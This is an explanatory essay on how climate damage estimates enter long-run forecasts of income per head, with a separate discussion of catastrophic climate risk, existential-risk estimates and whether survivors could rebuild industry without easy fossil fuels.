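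Economists can put a money value on deaths, as Adhami and colleagues did for population growth. In 2022 Tamma Carleton and co-authors valued the extra risk of death from warming, including what people would spend to protect themselves, at about 3.2% of world GDP in 2100 with very high emissions. That is as large as the whole loss in DICE at 3°C. Kevin Rennert and co-authors (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, added up losses in health, farming, energy use and coastal flooding to find the harm done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. They got $185, and deaths from heat accounted for about half of it. (Much of the rise from the $44 in the older DICE model came from giving future harm more weight, not from finding more of it.)

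Nobody has a convincing price for the loss of ecosystems. The IPCC expects warming of 2°C to destroy almost all of the world's warm-water coral reefs. National accounts would record only the resulting fall in income from fishing and tourism.

Conflict would kill people and lower GDP, but researchers dispute its link to heat. Hsiang, Burke and Miguel reviewed 60 studies in 2013 and concluded that an unusually hot or wet period raises the frequency of conflict between groups by about 14%. Other researchers replied that the review had favoured studies that found a link. Poverty, weak governments and recent wars are stronger causes of conflict, and heat probably matters most where they are already present.

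Adding a value for deaths would roughly double the lowest GDP estimates but make little difference to the highest. The formulas also describe gradual change and almost entirely omit the possibility of a catastrophe.

### Where the losses fall

Most of the poorest countries are already hotter than the 13°C or so at which economies seem to do best. More of their people work outdoors or on farms, and fewer can afford to cool their homes. Nath and colleagues project that 3.7°C of warming would leave sub-Saharan Africa's GDP 21% lower than otherwise in 2099, and Europe's 0.6% higher. Kotz, Levermann and Wenz also found the largest losses in Africa and South Asia, though they expected Europe and North America to lose as well. Bilal and Känzig find a smaller contrast, in which warm and poor countries seem to lose more from a rise in global temperature but cold countries lose too. Their estimates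 for separate groups of countries are noisy.

Most of this difference disappears when losses are expressed as a percentage of world GDP. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 15% of the world's people but only about 3% of its GDP, so at today's shares a 21% loss there would lower world GDP by just 0.6%. Weighting by population instead of GDP would make the same loss count five times as much. People in the region also have the least to spare, since many of the countries where Mahler expects extreme poverty to last until 2050 are there.

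## How should climate projections enter a forecast of prosperity?

Damage estimates give the share of income that warming takes away, so a forecaster can use them only after working out what income would have been without the warming. In its simplest form the calculation is

$$\frac{Y_T}{Y_0} = (1+g)^T(1-L),$$

where $Y_0$ is income per head now and $Y_T$ is income per head $T$ years later. Baseline growth, $g$, is the yearly growth that the forecast assumes before subtracting the effects of future warming, and $L$ is the share lost. If income would have quadrupled and warming costs 20% of it, people end up 3.2 times as rich as they are now. Someone who took "20% poorer" to mean poorer than today would expect 0.8 times, and would be wrong by a factor of four.

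Nobody knows $g$ or $L$ at all precisely, so a forecaster has to work with ranges. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the outcome to forecast.
2. Take a range of baseline growth rates, with probabilities.
3. Take a range of warming, with probabilities, and measure it from today.
4. Convert the warming into lost income with several damage estimates.
5. Add the harm that GDP leaves out.
6. Give catastrophe a probability of its own.

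### Which number to forecast

Most forecasters choose GDP per head because damage estimates come in that unit. They must also choose how to summarize a range of futures, and the average can mislead. If growth over the next 75 years is equally likely to be 1% or 3% a year, income ends up at 2.1 or 9.2 times today's level. The average is 5.6, although steady 2% growth would give only 4.4, because the fast case raises the average by more than the slow case lowers it. The median, the level that half of the futures exceed, avoids this problem, especially if the forecaster also reports a low case.

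### Growth before damage

Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, estimated the odds from the historical record. They took income per head in 113 countries between 1900 and 2017, filtered out fluctuations shorter than about 15 years, and described each country as

$$y_{it} = f_t + c_{it}.$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the logarithm of income per head in country $i$ and year $t$, $f_t$ is a path shared by all countries, and $c_{it}$ is the country's distance from that path. The shared path closely follows the rich countries. Countries drift back towards it very slowly, and the estimated time for half of a gap to close is between 78 and 502 years.

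They use the model to project that world income per head will grow by 2.0% a year over the next century in the middle case, with a two-in-three chance of a rate between 1.1% and 3.0%. Over a hundred years, the lower rate would make people three times as rich, and the higher rate 19 times as rich. *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) compares a survey of experts with a statistical method and gets nearly the same answer, a median of 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100 with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

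A third set of projections, from the research institute Resources for the Future, is gloomier. *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021) describes interviews of about two hours each with ten economists, who gave ranges for growth in rich countries as far ahead as 2300. The economists also answered eleven test questions whose answers the interviewers already knew, so that the team could give more weight to those who judged their own uncertainty well. Most expected slower growth than in the past hundred years. The team then gave more weight to the simulated futures of Müller and colleagues that fitted the economists' answers, relying more on those answers for later years. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* uses the result to value the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide.

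The SSP income projections have no probabilities attached. In the original set, incomes grew over the century by an average of roughly 1% a year in SSP3, the storyline of rival regions, 2% in SSP2 and 3% in SSP5. In *Updating the economic projections of the SSPs*, Dellink, Chateau and colleagues (2024) kept the storylines but accounted for the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and new population figures. This lowered most of the incomes for 2100 by 10% to 25%, which amounts to growth that is slower by about 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points a year. The old and new sets use different prices, which explains part of any difference in their dollar figures, so a forecaster should compare growth rates instead.

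Growth could be slower than in SSP3, the slowest storyline, where it is about 1%. Roughly 15% of futures fall below that rate in the distribution of Müller and colleagues. Nearly half do in the Resources for the Future projections, because their median is only slightly above SSP3. Treating the storylines as equally likely would also be arbitrary. The US government did this with an earlier set of five scenarios, and a National Academies panel pointed out that it had given no reason for the weights.

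*Long-Term Projections of the World Economy* (Liu and McKibbin, 2025) reports that existing studies generally expect growth in world income per head to keep slowing in the coming decades. Artificial intelligence could raise growth instead. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), experts expected the American economy to grow by around 4% a year by 2050 if AI systems came to surpass people at many mental and physical tasks, compared with 1.7% in typical long-run forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute collected these answers between October 2025 and February 2026 from economists, AI specialists and people with a record of accurate forecasts. The experts disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. A forecaster who takes these answers seriously should raise the upper end of the growth range but leave the lower end where it is, because the answers depend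 on rapid AI progress that may not come.

### Subtracting the damage once

The storyline incomes deliberately leave out climate damage. Van Vuuren and colleagues asked modelling teams for runs in which warming has no effect on farming, energy use, economic growth or nature. One reason is that other researchers will use the runs to estimate those effects, and would count them twice if the runs already included them. The other is that the economic models can represent only some kinds of harm, so any total they gave for climate damage would be partial and somewhat arbitrary.

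Van Vuuren and colleagues call their scenarios plausible only on the assumption that climate change has no impacts, and they note that this assumption matters most for the high-end scenarios. In the high scenario, the world is about 3.3°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100, but incomes are the same as they would be if the warming did no harm. A forecast that uses those incomes therefore leaves out climate damage.

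Other forecasts already subtract the cost of warming. *OECD global long-run economic scenarios* (Guillemette, 2025) describes a model that includes this cost for the first time. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the scenarios as illustrations, not predictions. In the model, warming makes workers less productive, which in turn leaves them with less capital. This loss of capital accounts for about a third of the total loss. Growth in output per head slows from about 2% a year to 1¼% by 2050, according to *New OECD long-run scenarios focus on the trade-off between carbon mitigation* (Guillemette, 2025). Warming reaches 2.5°C in 2100, and damage rises from about 1¾% of world output today to nearly 9%, or to 36% with a steeper damage curve.

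By a rough calculation, people on the OECD's main path would be about 2.8 times as rich in 2100 as they are now, after subtracting climate damage. Subtracting the 9% damage again would lower this to 2.5, a small error. With the steeper damage curve, people would be about twice as rich, and subtracting the damage a second time would wrongly cut that to 1.3.

Double counting can also happen unintentionally. Rennert and colleagues planned to subtract climate damage later, so they asked their economists to project growth without further climate change or new climate policy. Only two of the ten supplied adjusted figures. Several of the others said they could not separate climate from other risks, and the group named climate change more often than any other cause of low growth. The low end of those projections therefore probably already includes some climate damage.

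Growth rates taken from history have the same problem, since the planet warmed by about 1°C during the 118 years that Müller and colleagues' data cover. Emmerling and colleagues argue that the IMF's forecasts work as a baseline without climate shocks, because temperature changes help to explain actual growth but not the forecasts. But forecasters start from past growth rates, so their forecasts presumably include the effect of warming at its past pace and miss only the effect of a change in pace.

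Historical growth already includes the losses from past warming, and the size of those losses depends on the damage estimate. If each degree costs 3.5% of income, past warming took only about 0.03 points a year off growth, which a forecaster can ignore. If each degree costs 20%, it took off about 0.2 points a year, somewhat under half of the annual loss from another 1.4°C over the next 75 years. Someone who extends the historical growth rate should then subtract about 17% from projected income for the future warming, not the full 28%. A forecaster who uses a large damage estimate should also assume higher baseline growth, because growth without warming would have been faster than the record shows.

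### Warming, and its link to growth

A forecaster can use a distribution for warming in 2100 like the one above, with a middle estimate of 2.6°C and a 90% range of about 1.6 to 3.8°C. Rennert and colleagues asked another ten experts about future emissions and arrived at almost the same middle estimate, with about a 20% chance that warming stays below 2°C. The planet has already warmed by about 1.4°C, and today's incomes already reflect whatever harm that has done, so the forecaster needs to subtract only the loss from the remaining 1.2°C or so.

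Using the highest scenario as the expected one can reverse the conclusion. The retired top scenario led to 4.6°C, or 3.2°C more than now. If each degree lowers income by 20%, that warming lowers it by 64%, and an economy with baseline growth of 1% a year ends the 75 years about a quarter poorer than today. With 1.4°C of warming from now instead, the same economy ends up about 50% richer than today.

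Growth and warming also depend on each other. Suppose emissions start at 40 billion tonnes a year and emissions per unit of GDP keep falling by about 2% a year, close to the recent rate. If the economy grows by 2% a year, emissions stay level and add about 1.3°C over 75 years. Growth of 3% would add about 1.9°C, and growth of 1% about 0.9°C. A forecast that treats growth and warming as unrelated therefore underestimates warming in rich futures and overestimates it in poor ones.

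The error in average income is modest. Even if each degree of warming reduced income by 20%, the extra 0.6°C would reduce it by 12%, while the extra percentage point of growth would double it. But coral reefs and people who do not share in the growth would still face the extra heat.

The link between growth and emissions may also weaken or reverse, because richer societies can afford to replace fossil fuels sooner. Several of the emissions experts whom Rennert and colleagues interviewed expected fast growth to raise emissions until at least 2050 and then most likely to bring rapid and complete decarbonisation. They thought slow growth would lower emissions but also weaken climate policy. Rennert and colleagues therefore drew emissions for each simulated future from the experts' answers for that level of income. Without such a correction, Christensen and colleagues concluded in 2018 that there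 was a more than 35% chance that carbon dioxide concentrations would exceed those in the most severe scenario, the forerunner of SSP5-8.5. Cheap renewable energy has since made that estimate far too high.

### Turning degrees into losses

Estimates based on each country's own weather suggest that each further degree of warming lowers GDP by 2% to 4%, while Bilal and Känzig's estimates, based on global temperature, exceed 20%. A forecaster should calculate the outcome with both kinds of estimate and weight the results. Relying on one study is risky, as central banks found when the Potsdam study behind their scenarios was retracted.

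Each estimate also has its own margin of error, on top of the uncertainty about warming. *Uncertain impacts on economic growth when stabilizing global temperatures*, a 2018 comparison of warming of 1.5°C and 2°C, warns that ignoring any one source of uncertainty gives "spurious precision". In its results for Russia, the effect of warming on growth is distinguishable from zero when only uncertainty in the economic equation is counted, but not when uncertainty about the climate is added.

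A forecast should list harm outside GDP separately. Carleton and co-authors value the extra deaths from heat at a little under 1.5% of world GDP, when their estimate is scaled down to another 1.4°C of warming. This is the money value of lost lives, so a forecast should not present it as a fall in income. A forecaster must also check what a damage estimate already includes. Barrage and Nordhaus's formula already allows for tipping points and unmeasured harm, so adding another allowance would count them twice. The estimates from past weather include neither.

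### A worked example

The table below is an illustration, not a forecast. It shows income per head as a multiple of today's, assuming 75 years of growth and a further 1.4°C of warming, which would bring the total to about 2.8°C, slightly above the middle estimate. At that further warming, losses of 3.5% and 20% per degree amount to 4.9% and 28% of income.

| Baseline growth | No further damage | Loss of 3.5% per degree | Loss of 20% per degree | Loss that would cancel all growth |
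|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 77% |
| 1% a year | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 53% |
| 0.5% a year | 1.45 | 1.4 | 1.05 | 31% |

The last column comes from setting the final income equal to today's, which gives a break-even loss of

$$L^* = 1 - \frac{1}{(1+g)^T}.$$

Another 1.4°C of warming would leave people no richer in 75 years than they are now only if each degree cost 55% of income with baseline growth of 2% a year, 38% with growth of 1%, or 22% with growth of 0.5%. Bilal and Känzig estimate a loss of 22% per degree from the broader of their two datasets. By that estimate, the warming would cancel 75 years of growth at 0.5% a year, but not growth near the historical average.

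Baseline growth has the largest effect on the answer. Start from 2% growth and a loss of 3.5% per degree, which gives 4.2, and change one input at a time:

- If growth varies from 1.1% to 3.0%, the result varies from 2.2 to 8.7.
- If total warming varies from 1.6 to 3.8°C, the result varies only from 4.4 to 4.0.
- If the loss per degree varies from 2% to 20%, the result varies from 4.3 to 3.2.

Combining the hottest outcome with the largest loss gives 2.3, about the same as cutting growth to 1.1% and leaving the climate inputs alone.

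A forecaster can also estimate rough probabilities by fitting a bell curve to the range of Müller and colleagues. This gives about a 2% chance that the average person would be poorer in 75 years than now without further climate damage. A climate loss of 4.9% barely changes that chance, but a loss of 28% raises it to about 6%, and a loss of 53% to about 16%. These estimates are probably a little low, because the original distribution has wider tails than a bell curve.

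Climate policy matters even though baseline growth is important to the forecast. Governments know fairly well how to reduce emissions but have no reliable way to raise long-run growth by a percentage point. A loss of 28% would also be among the largest avoidable losses in economic history.

### A separate line for catastrophe

All the growth ranges above assume that civilisation survives. Rennert and colleagues set aside one economist's answers because they allowed for civilisation-ending events, which were outside the survey's scope and distorted the combined result. They also dropped the most extreme simulated futures, such as those in which incomes shrink by more than 1% a year on average until 2300. No country in the historical data has had growth that low for even a century.

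This is a sensible way to produce a range for ordinary futures, but the low end of that range does not include collapse. Averaging collapse into expected income would hide the risk. If there were a 1% chance of an event that destroyed nearly all production, expected income in the example would fall only from 4.2 to about 4.16 times today's, a smaller change than a slightly different damage estimate would cause. The forecast should instead give the chance of collapse separately from the range of incomes if it does not happen.

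A forecaster also has to decide how much warming ends the range of ordinary damage. Barrage and Nordhaus warn against using their formula above 4°C, so 4°C is a reasonable boundary. The distribution for 2100 gives about a 3% chance of exceeding it.

### If warming slows growth itself

The calculation so far treats damage as a share of income lost by 2100. If heat instead slows growth for as long as it lasts, the loss depends on how long the world stays hot as well as on the final temperature. Suppose the world warms steadily by 1.4°C over 75 years, and each degree cuts yearly growth by a full percentage point.

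| Baseline growth | Income after 75 years (today = 1) | Growth in the last year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 2.6 | 0.6% |
| 1% a year | 1.25 | −0.4% |
| 0.5% a year | 0.86 | −0.9% |

In the middle row, people are still a quarter richer in 2100 than now, but by then income has been falling for about twenty years. A forecast that gave only the level in 2100 would show the gain but not the decline, so forecasts should also give the growth rate at the end of the period.

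An effect of a full point per degree is probably too large, given the evidence from Nath and colleagues that shared technology eventually brings a hot country's growth back in line with the rest. That evidence is less reassuring for the world as a whole, because the leading economies have nobody to catch up with. If heat slowed invention there, growth would slow everywhere and stay slower. Nath and colleagues include such an effect, which adds close to one percentage point to their loss in 2099, but they caution that they have no direct evidence for its size. The table is therefore a stress test and deserves a small weight until someone measures how heat affects research.

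### What the world average hides

The same percentage loss removes a larger share of the rise in income where growth is slow. In the worked example, a loss of 3.5% per degree removes about 6% of the rise that an economy growing by 2% a year would have had. Nath and colleagues estimate that 3.7°C of warming would reduce income in sub-Saharan Africa by 21%, which scales down to about 8% for another 1.4°C. If baseline growth there were only 0.5% a year, warming would leave income at 1.34 times today's level instead of 1.45, removing about a quarter of the rise.

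Poor countries face a real risk of slow growth. In the middle case of Müller and colleagues, poorer countries grow faster than rich ones, but their futures are also less certain. The 90% range for Liberia includes the possibility that it will still be poorer in fifty years than it was in the 1960s. If countries keep changing places in the income ranking at the rate they did between 1960 and 2017, a country in the poorest quarter has more than a 75% chance of still being in the poorer half after 280 years.

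A forecaster can run the calculation country by country and report how many people end up poorer than now. But the data are weakest for the countries where this matters most. *Basic Drivers* (2025), a database of updated storyline incomes from IIASA, a research institute in Austria, marks its figures for Afghanistan, Palestine, Syria and Venezuela as too unreliable for work on single countries. Guillemette's scenarios also leave out heat deaths and migration, though both could be important in some countries. National averages hide differences within countries too, such as those between a farm labourer and an office worker in the same hot country.

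### How much precision the ranges deserve

Van Vuuren and colleagues decline to assign probabilities to their scenarios, and the growth ranges support their caution. The width of Müller and colleagues' range depends heavily on how far the long-run growth rate can drift. Their 118 years of data contain little information about that, so most of the result comes from an assumption they chose in advance. When they allow more drift, the range widens and the middle estimate falls.

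They also tested the method by using data up to 1977 to forecast where each country would stand relative to the shared path in the following decades. About half of the countries ended up in the lowest quarter of their predicted range, when only a quarter should have. Forecasts starting in 1987 and 1997 did better.

It is better to publish rounded probabilities and show how they change with the assumptions than to give none, because anyone who plans for 2100 has to weigh the possibilities somehow, and hidden weights are harder to criticise than published ones. In the worked example, a loss of 28% gave about a 6% chance that people would be poorer than now. If the middle estimate of baseline growth is 1.5% instead of 2%, which many of the economists Rennert and colleagues interviewed might find reasonable, the chance rises to about 14%.

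## Could warming or the loss of easy fossil fuels end progress for good?

The income forecasts above assume that civilisation survives, but it might not. Warming could cause a collapse, or another disaster could cause one and leave survivors unable to rebuild industry because earlier generations had burned the easily mined coal. A collapse caused by warming this century looks very unlikely on present evidence, although nobody can rule it out. It is harder to say whether survivors could rebuild, because industry has arisen only once.

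### How warming could lead to collapse

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that scientists have badly neglected the worst outcomes of climate change. It defines a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's people together with severe disruption of essential systems such as food. It classes warming of 3°C or more by 2100 as extreme. Under the scenario weights used earlier, warming that high has about a 30% chance.

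Heat can kill directly. People cool themselves by sweating, but sweat evaporates slowly in humid air, so physiologists use the wet-bulb temperature, the reading from a thermometer wrapped in a damp cloth. At a wet-bulb temperature of about 35°C, even a healthy person resting in the shade would die within hours. Kemp and colleagues use a cruder measure, an average annual temperature above 29°C. About 30 million people live in such places now, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast, and around two billion could by 2070. Most of them would survive as long as they had water, shade and electricity. The worst case is probably a combination of disasters, such as a cyclone that destroys the power grid just before a heatwave.

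Harvests could also fail in several places at once. In 2018 Michelle Tigchelaar and co-authors calculated how often the four largest maize exporters would all lose more than a tenth of their crop in the same year. This almost never happens now, but the chance would be 7% a year at 2°C of warming and 86% at 4°C. Kemp and colleagues cite these figures, but they mistake the four countries' 87% share of maize exports for their share of production. The calculation compares future harvests with today's and assumes that breeders develop no maize that is more heat-tolerant. Most maize feeds animals or becomes fuel, so a shortage would reduce meat and ethanol production before it caused famine, unless frightened governments banned food exports.

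The most alarming possible tipping point is the breakup of the low clouds that shade subtropical oceans. In some simulations, this happens once carbon dioxide passes about 1,200 parts per million, and it adds 8°C of warming within years or decades. Reaching that level from today's 425 would take about 11,000 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide, if 55% of it stayed in the air. That is nearly three times what people emit this century in the new high scenario. It is also about the top of the range for emissions from burning all recoverable fossil fuels in John Halstead's *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022), a review written as research for MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*.

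Other tipping points need much less warming. The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm water north, and its collapse would cool the North Atlantic and probably weaken the monsoons of India and West Africa. Halstead reports that the chance of collapse in models is 1% to 5% for 4°C of warming, but thinks the models understate it. Sybren Drijfhout and co-authors reported in 2025 that, in models run beyond 2100, the circulation shut down in 70% of runs with high emissions, 37% with intermediate emissions and 25% with low emissions. The West Antarctic ice sheet may start an irreversible retreat at about 2°C. Halstead says its collapse could raise the sea by around five metres in a century, enough to flood many large Asian cities. People would have time to leave, but the cost would be enormous.

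None of these changes would make the planet uninhabitable. According to Halstead, a runaway greenhouse effect would need at least 3,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, more than burning all the recoverable fuel could produce. The Earth has been as much as 17°C warmer without losing all its life. Kemp and colleagues reply that carbon is now entering the air faster than at any known time in geological history, so the past is an imperfect guide.

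The remaining way warming could end progress for good is through conflict. Crop failures in a poor country could help start a civil war, which could draw in neighbours that may have nuclear weapons. Kemp and colleagues found that many of the places likely to become extremely hot are in states that are already fragile. Halstead thinks warming could plausibly add to tension between India and Pakistan or India and China, but can hardly see it causing a war between the United States and Russia or China.

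Kemp and colleagues worry most about several of these shocks arriving together, much as bank failures spread between countries in 2008. The evidence comes from history, since no experiment can test this. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp surveyed hundreds of states over some five thousand years and concluded that inequality and exploitation by elites made them fragile. Ordinary people were often better off after a collapse, because they could go back to farming without paying tribute. Kemp expects a modern collapse to be much worse, since few people can now feed themselves and several governments have nuclear weapons. The historical cases are decent evidence that a change in climate can bring down a state already in trouble. As Kemp and colleagues accept, they are weaker evidence about a world that can ship grain between continents.

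### What the critics dispute

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie replied in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* that scientists already pay a great deal of attention to extreme futures. About half the mentions of scenarios in recent IPCC reports on impacts were of the highest scenario or its forerunner. Kemp, Xu and colleagues answered in *Reply to Burgess et al* that counting scenarios is a poor measure of research on catastrophe. They are right about that, because a study of maize yields in a very hot world does not examine whether hunger would bring down governments.

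Burgess and colleagues also point out that on a plausible high path, with 2.1 to 3.5°C of warming, losses would be about 2% to 15% of GDP in 2100, and that incomes more than double in most countries even in the most pessimistic storyline. This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary damage adds up to collapse. It does not answer Kemp and colleagues, because the models behind those percentages leave out wars, financial crises and failing states.

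Another argument is that exaggerating dangers does harm. Fear of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries, and in 2021 Sri Lanka's government banned synthetic fertiliser over pollution, which helped cause a farming crisis. These cases are reasons to speak carefully about catastrophe, but they are not evidence about how likely one is.

The retirement of the highest emissions scenario supports the critics on physics. Without that scenario, warming this century would not break up ocean clouds or reach the 6 to 9°C that might melt East Antarctica. The heat exposure that Kemp and colleagues projected for 2070 would also come later, because they assumed 2.8°C by then and the medium scenario reaches that only near 2100. Their estimate of two billion people exposed also assumed high population growth.

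But harvest shocks, a weakening Atlantic circulation and the loss of West Antarctic ice remain possible at 2 to 3°C. Breakthrough Institute's *Why I Stopped Being A Climate Catastrophist* argues that it is suspicious that advocates lowered the threshold for catastrophe from 5°C to 3°C as projections fell. It also says that per capita deaths from extreme weather have fallen by a factor of 25 or more over the past century despite the warming. That is strong evidence that wealth and warning systems protect people, but only at the levels of warming reached so far. The article also puts the worst case at 3°C or less, which is too low. Skeptical Science's *Getting climate risk wrong* notes that more than 4°C remains possible even on the path the world seems to be following.

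### Weitzman's dismal theorem

If catastrophe is unlikely but extremely bad, it may still matter more than everything else. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman made this argument formal in 2009. The expected harm from warming is

$$E[L] = \int L(T)\,p(T)\,dT,$$

where $L(T)$ is the harm to welfare at warming $T$ and $p(T)$ is the probability density of that much warming. Everything depends on whether harm grows faster than probability shrinks. A bell curve has thin tails, which means that its probabilities fall extremely fast far from the middle. In a fat-tailed distribution they fall slowly, for instance in proportion to $T^{-5}$. Weitzman thought fat tails were the right choice because nobody has observed a planet warming by 8°C, and a statistician who must estimate the spread of outcomes from little data ends up with a fat tail. A simplified example shows what follows.

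1. Suppose that each extra degree halves people's income, and that each halving of income doubles the harm to their welfare. Harm then grows like $2^T$.
2. With a bell curve, probability eventually falls faster than harm rises, so the expected harm is finite.
3. With the fat tail, going from 10 to 20°C multiplies the harm by 1,024 and divides the probability density by 32. Each further degree adds more to the total than the last, and the total has no limit.

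Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it means that people should give up almost everything they have to avoid the risk. Weitzman did not take it literally, and said that the harm must have some upper limit, such as the value of civilisation's survival. How much people should give up then depends heavily on where that limit is set.

Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. People do not behave as if the harm were unlimited, since they accept small risks of death every day. The same reasoning would justify unlimited spending against asteroids or any other hazard with a fat tail. When he tried very high climate sensitivities in the DICE model, disaster followed only if damage also rose very steeply and governments did nothing. His argument relies on people noticing the danger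 in time. Weitzman doubted that they would, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and the oceans warm slowly.

Nordhaus seems right about Weitzman's infinite result, which depends on temperatures that burning fossil fuels could hardly produce. Halstead's central estimate for burning all of them is 7°C of warming. A weaker version of Weitzman's point holds up well. The distribution for 2100 has about a 5% chance of warming above 3.8°C. If the rest of the tail follows a bell curve, the chance of more than 6°C is about two in a million. If the chance of exceeding a given temperature instead falls with the fourth power of that temperature, the chance of more than 6°C is 0.8%, some five thousand times higher. Past temperatures are very weak evidence about which is closer to the truth. Weitzman's co-author therefore argues, in BloombergQuint's *Why Alarm Over Climate Change Is Not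 Alarmism*, that the unlikely outcomes may matter far more than all the others. But some writers overstate the chance of extreme outcomes. Kemp and colleagues give an 18% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C, although the IPCC's range implies roughly that chance of exceeding 4°C.

### Putting a number on it

The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that climate change has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. He found no convincing way for warming to end humanity, but allowed for dangers scientists might have missed. He said the figure could easily be three times too high or too low. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he judged that the risk had fallen because expected emissions are lower and scientists have narrowed the range of estimates for climate sensitivity.

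Halstead went further and tried to model the risk, and several models of direct extinction gave less than about 1 in 100,000 over all time. His best guess for indirect risk, mainly from a war between great powers, is also around 1 in 100,000, and he struggled to get it above 1 in 1,000. According to a forum discussion titled *Climate change problem profile*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours guessed that warming adds at most about 1 in 1,000 to other existential risks.

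| Estimate | Event | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from climate change within a century | 1 in 1,000 | Judgement after reviewing the science |
| Halstead | Direct extinction, over all time | Under 1 in 100,000 | Several simple models |
| Halstead | Existential catastrophe by indirect routes | About 1 in 100,000 | Model of great-power war with guessed inputs |
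| 80,000 Hours | Contribution to other existential risks | At most about 1 in 1,000 | Guess |

Estimating indirect risk means multiplying several uncertain numbers. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a great-power war this century is 20%, that warming is responsible for 1% of that chance, and that one such war in 200 would permanently ruin civilisation. The indirect risk would then be 1 in 100,000. If warming's share and the chance of permanent ruin were each ten times higher, it would be 1 in 1,000. Nobody has data that could rule out either set of figures.

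The model may also be wrong. One commenter on *Summary of John Halstead's book-length report* agrees with the general direction but doubts that such reasoning can justify more than 99.9% confidence. If there is a 1% chance that Halstead missed something important, and the true risk would then be 5%, the overall risk is at least 1 in 2,000. That makes Ord's figure easier to defend than a very small one, although Ord had no better data.

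In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 people, some of them experts on particular risks and others "superforecasters" with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The main risk questions listed in the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* were about nuclear weapons, biological threats and AI, so the tournament produced no comparable figure for climate. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes how months of argument, with prizes for persuading others, failed to close such gaps.

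By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, found that the two groups had been about equally accurate. Their record gives no reason to trust one group's long-term figures over the other's, and skill at predicting the next three years may not carry over to the next eighty.

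### Why survivors would miss coal

A pandemic, a nuclear war or some other disaster could destroy industry without killing everyone. Baum and colleagues give industry similar chances of returning and of never returning in their tentative sketch of what might happen next. Lewis Dartnell, an astrobiologist who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilisation, asked in a 2015 essay for the magazine *Aeon* whether survivors could manage without fossil fuels.

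The hardest problem is reaching high enough temperatures. A blast furnace has to reach about 1,500°C, and a cement kiln has to be nearly as hot. Charcoal furnaces also have to be smaller than coke furnaces, because charcoal crumbles under a tall column of ore that coke can support. Mirrors that concentrate sunlight can raise steam for a turbine, but Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*, which reprints part of Dartnell's essay, explains that they have difficulty reaching the temperatures inside a blast furnace. Dartnell concludes that industry would still have to burn something.

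Cheap coal also helped people learn to build better steam engines. In a passage reprinted by Subrealism's *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016), Dartnell doubts that anyone would have tried wasteful early steam engines without plentiful coal. His argument applies Allen's account of the Industrial Revolution to the future. It is weaker if survivors know how a good engine works, because they could skip the worst designs. But they would still need accurate machine tools, since steam leaks out of a badly bored cylinder.

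Dartnell's alternative begins with water wheels and windmills, which medieval craftsmen could build, connected to generators made from magnets and copper wire. Survivors would burn wood for heat and electricity, and smelt iron with charcoal, as Brazil's steel industry still does on a large scale. Solar panels would come later, because they need extremely pure silicon, which takes an advanced industry to produce. Dartnell's verdict, quoted in Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*, is "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult."

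Whether forests could supply enough charcoal to make iron depends heavily on population. If 90% of humanity died, 800 million people would remain. Giving each of them 100 kilograms of iron a year, a little less than British ironworks made per head in 1850, would take nearly a fifth of the world's present forests. This assumes about nine hectares of woodland for each tonne of iron a year, as implied by the estimate for nineteenth-century Britain. At the same yields, supplying today's steel output would take more land than the Earth has. Modern plantations of fast-growing eucalyptus need far less land. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Dartnell expects forests to spread over abandoned farmland within a decade or two, but says a growing population would eventually face the same shortage of wood that England did under Elizabeth I.

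### What survivors would inherit

Survivors would have much less need to smelt ore than the first industrialists did. About 30 billion tonnes of steel are now in use, or nearly 40 tonnes for each of 800 million survivors. At 100 kilograms per person a year, that would last almost four centuries. An electric furnace melts a tonne of scrap with about half a megawatt-hour, so recycling steel at that rate would take less than 1% of the electricity that dams generate today. Dartnell points out that even badly rusted steel is a rich ore. However, *To What End?*, on Tom Murphy's blog Do the Math, predicts that corrosion would make recycling fail after hundreds or thousands of rounds. Concrete is much harder to reuse, and farmers would already have used up much of the accessible phosphate rock for fertiliser.

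Knowledge is a large advantage if it lasts. Survivors would know from the start that germs cause disease and that a spinning magnet can produce a current, and they could take apart the machines they found. But Dartnell thinks today's libraries explain advanced methods without the steps that lead up to them. Long Now describes how the designer Thomas Thwaites tried to build a toaster from raw materials, and it worked for thirty seconds. The knowledge would also fade if recovery took many generations.

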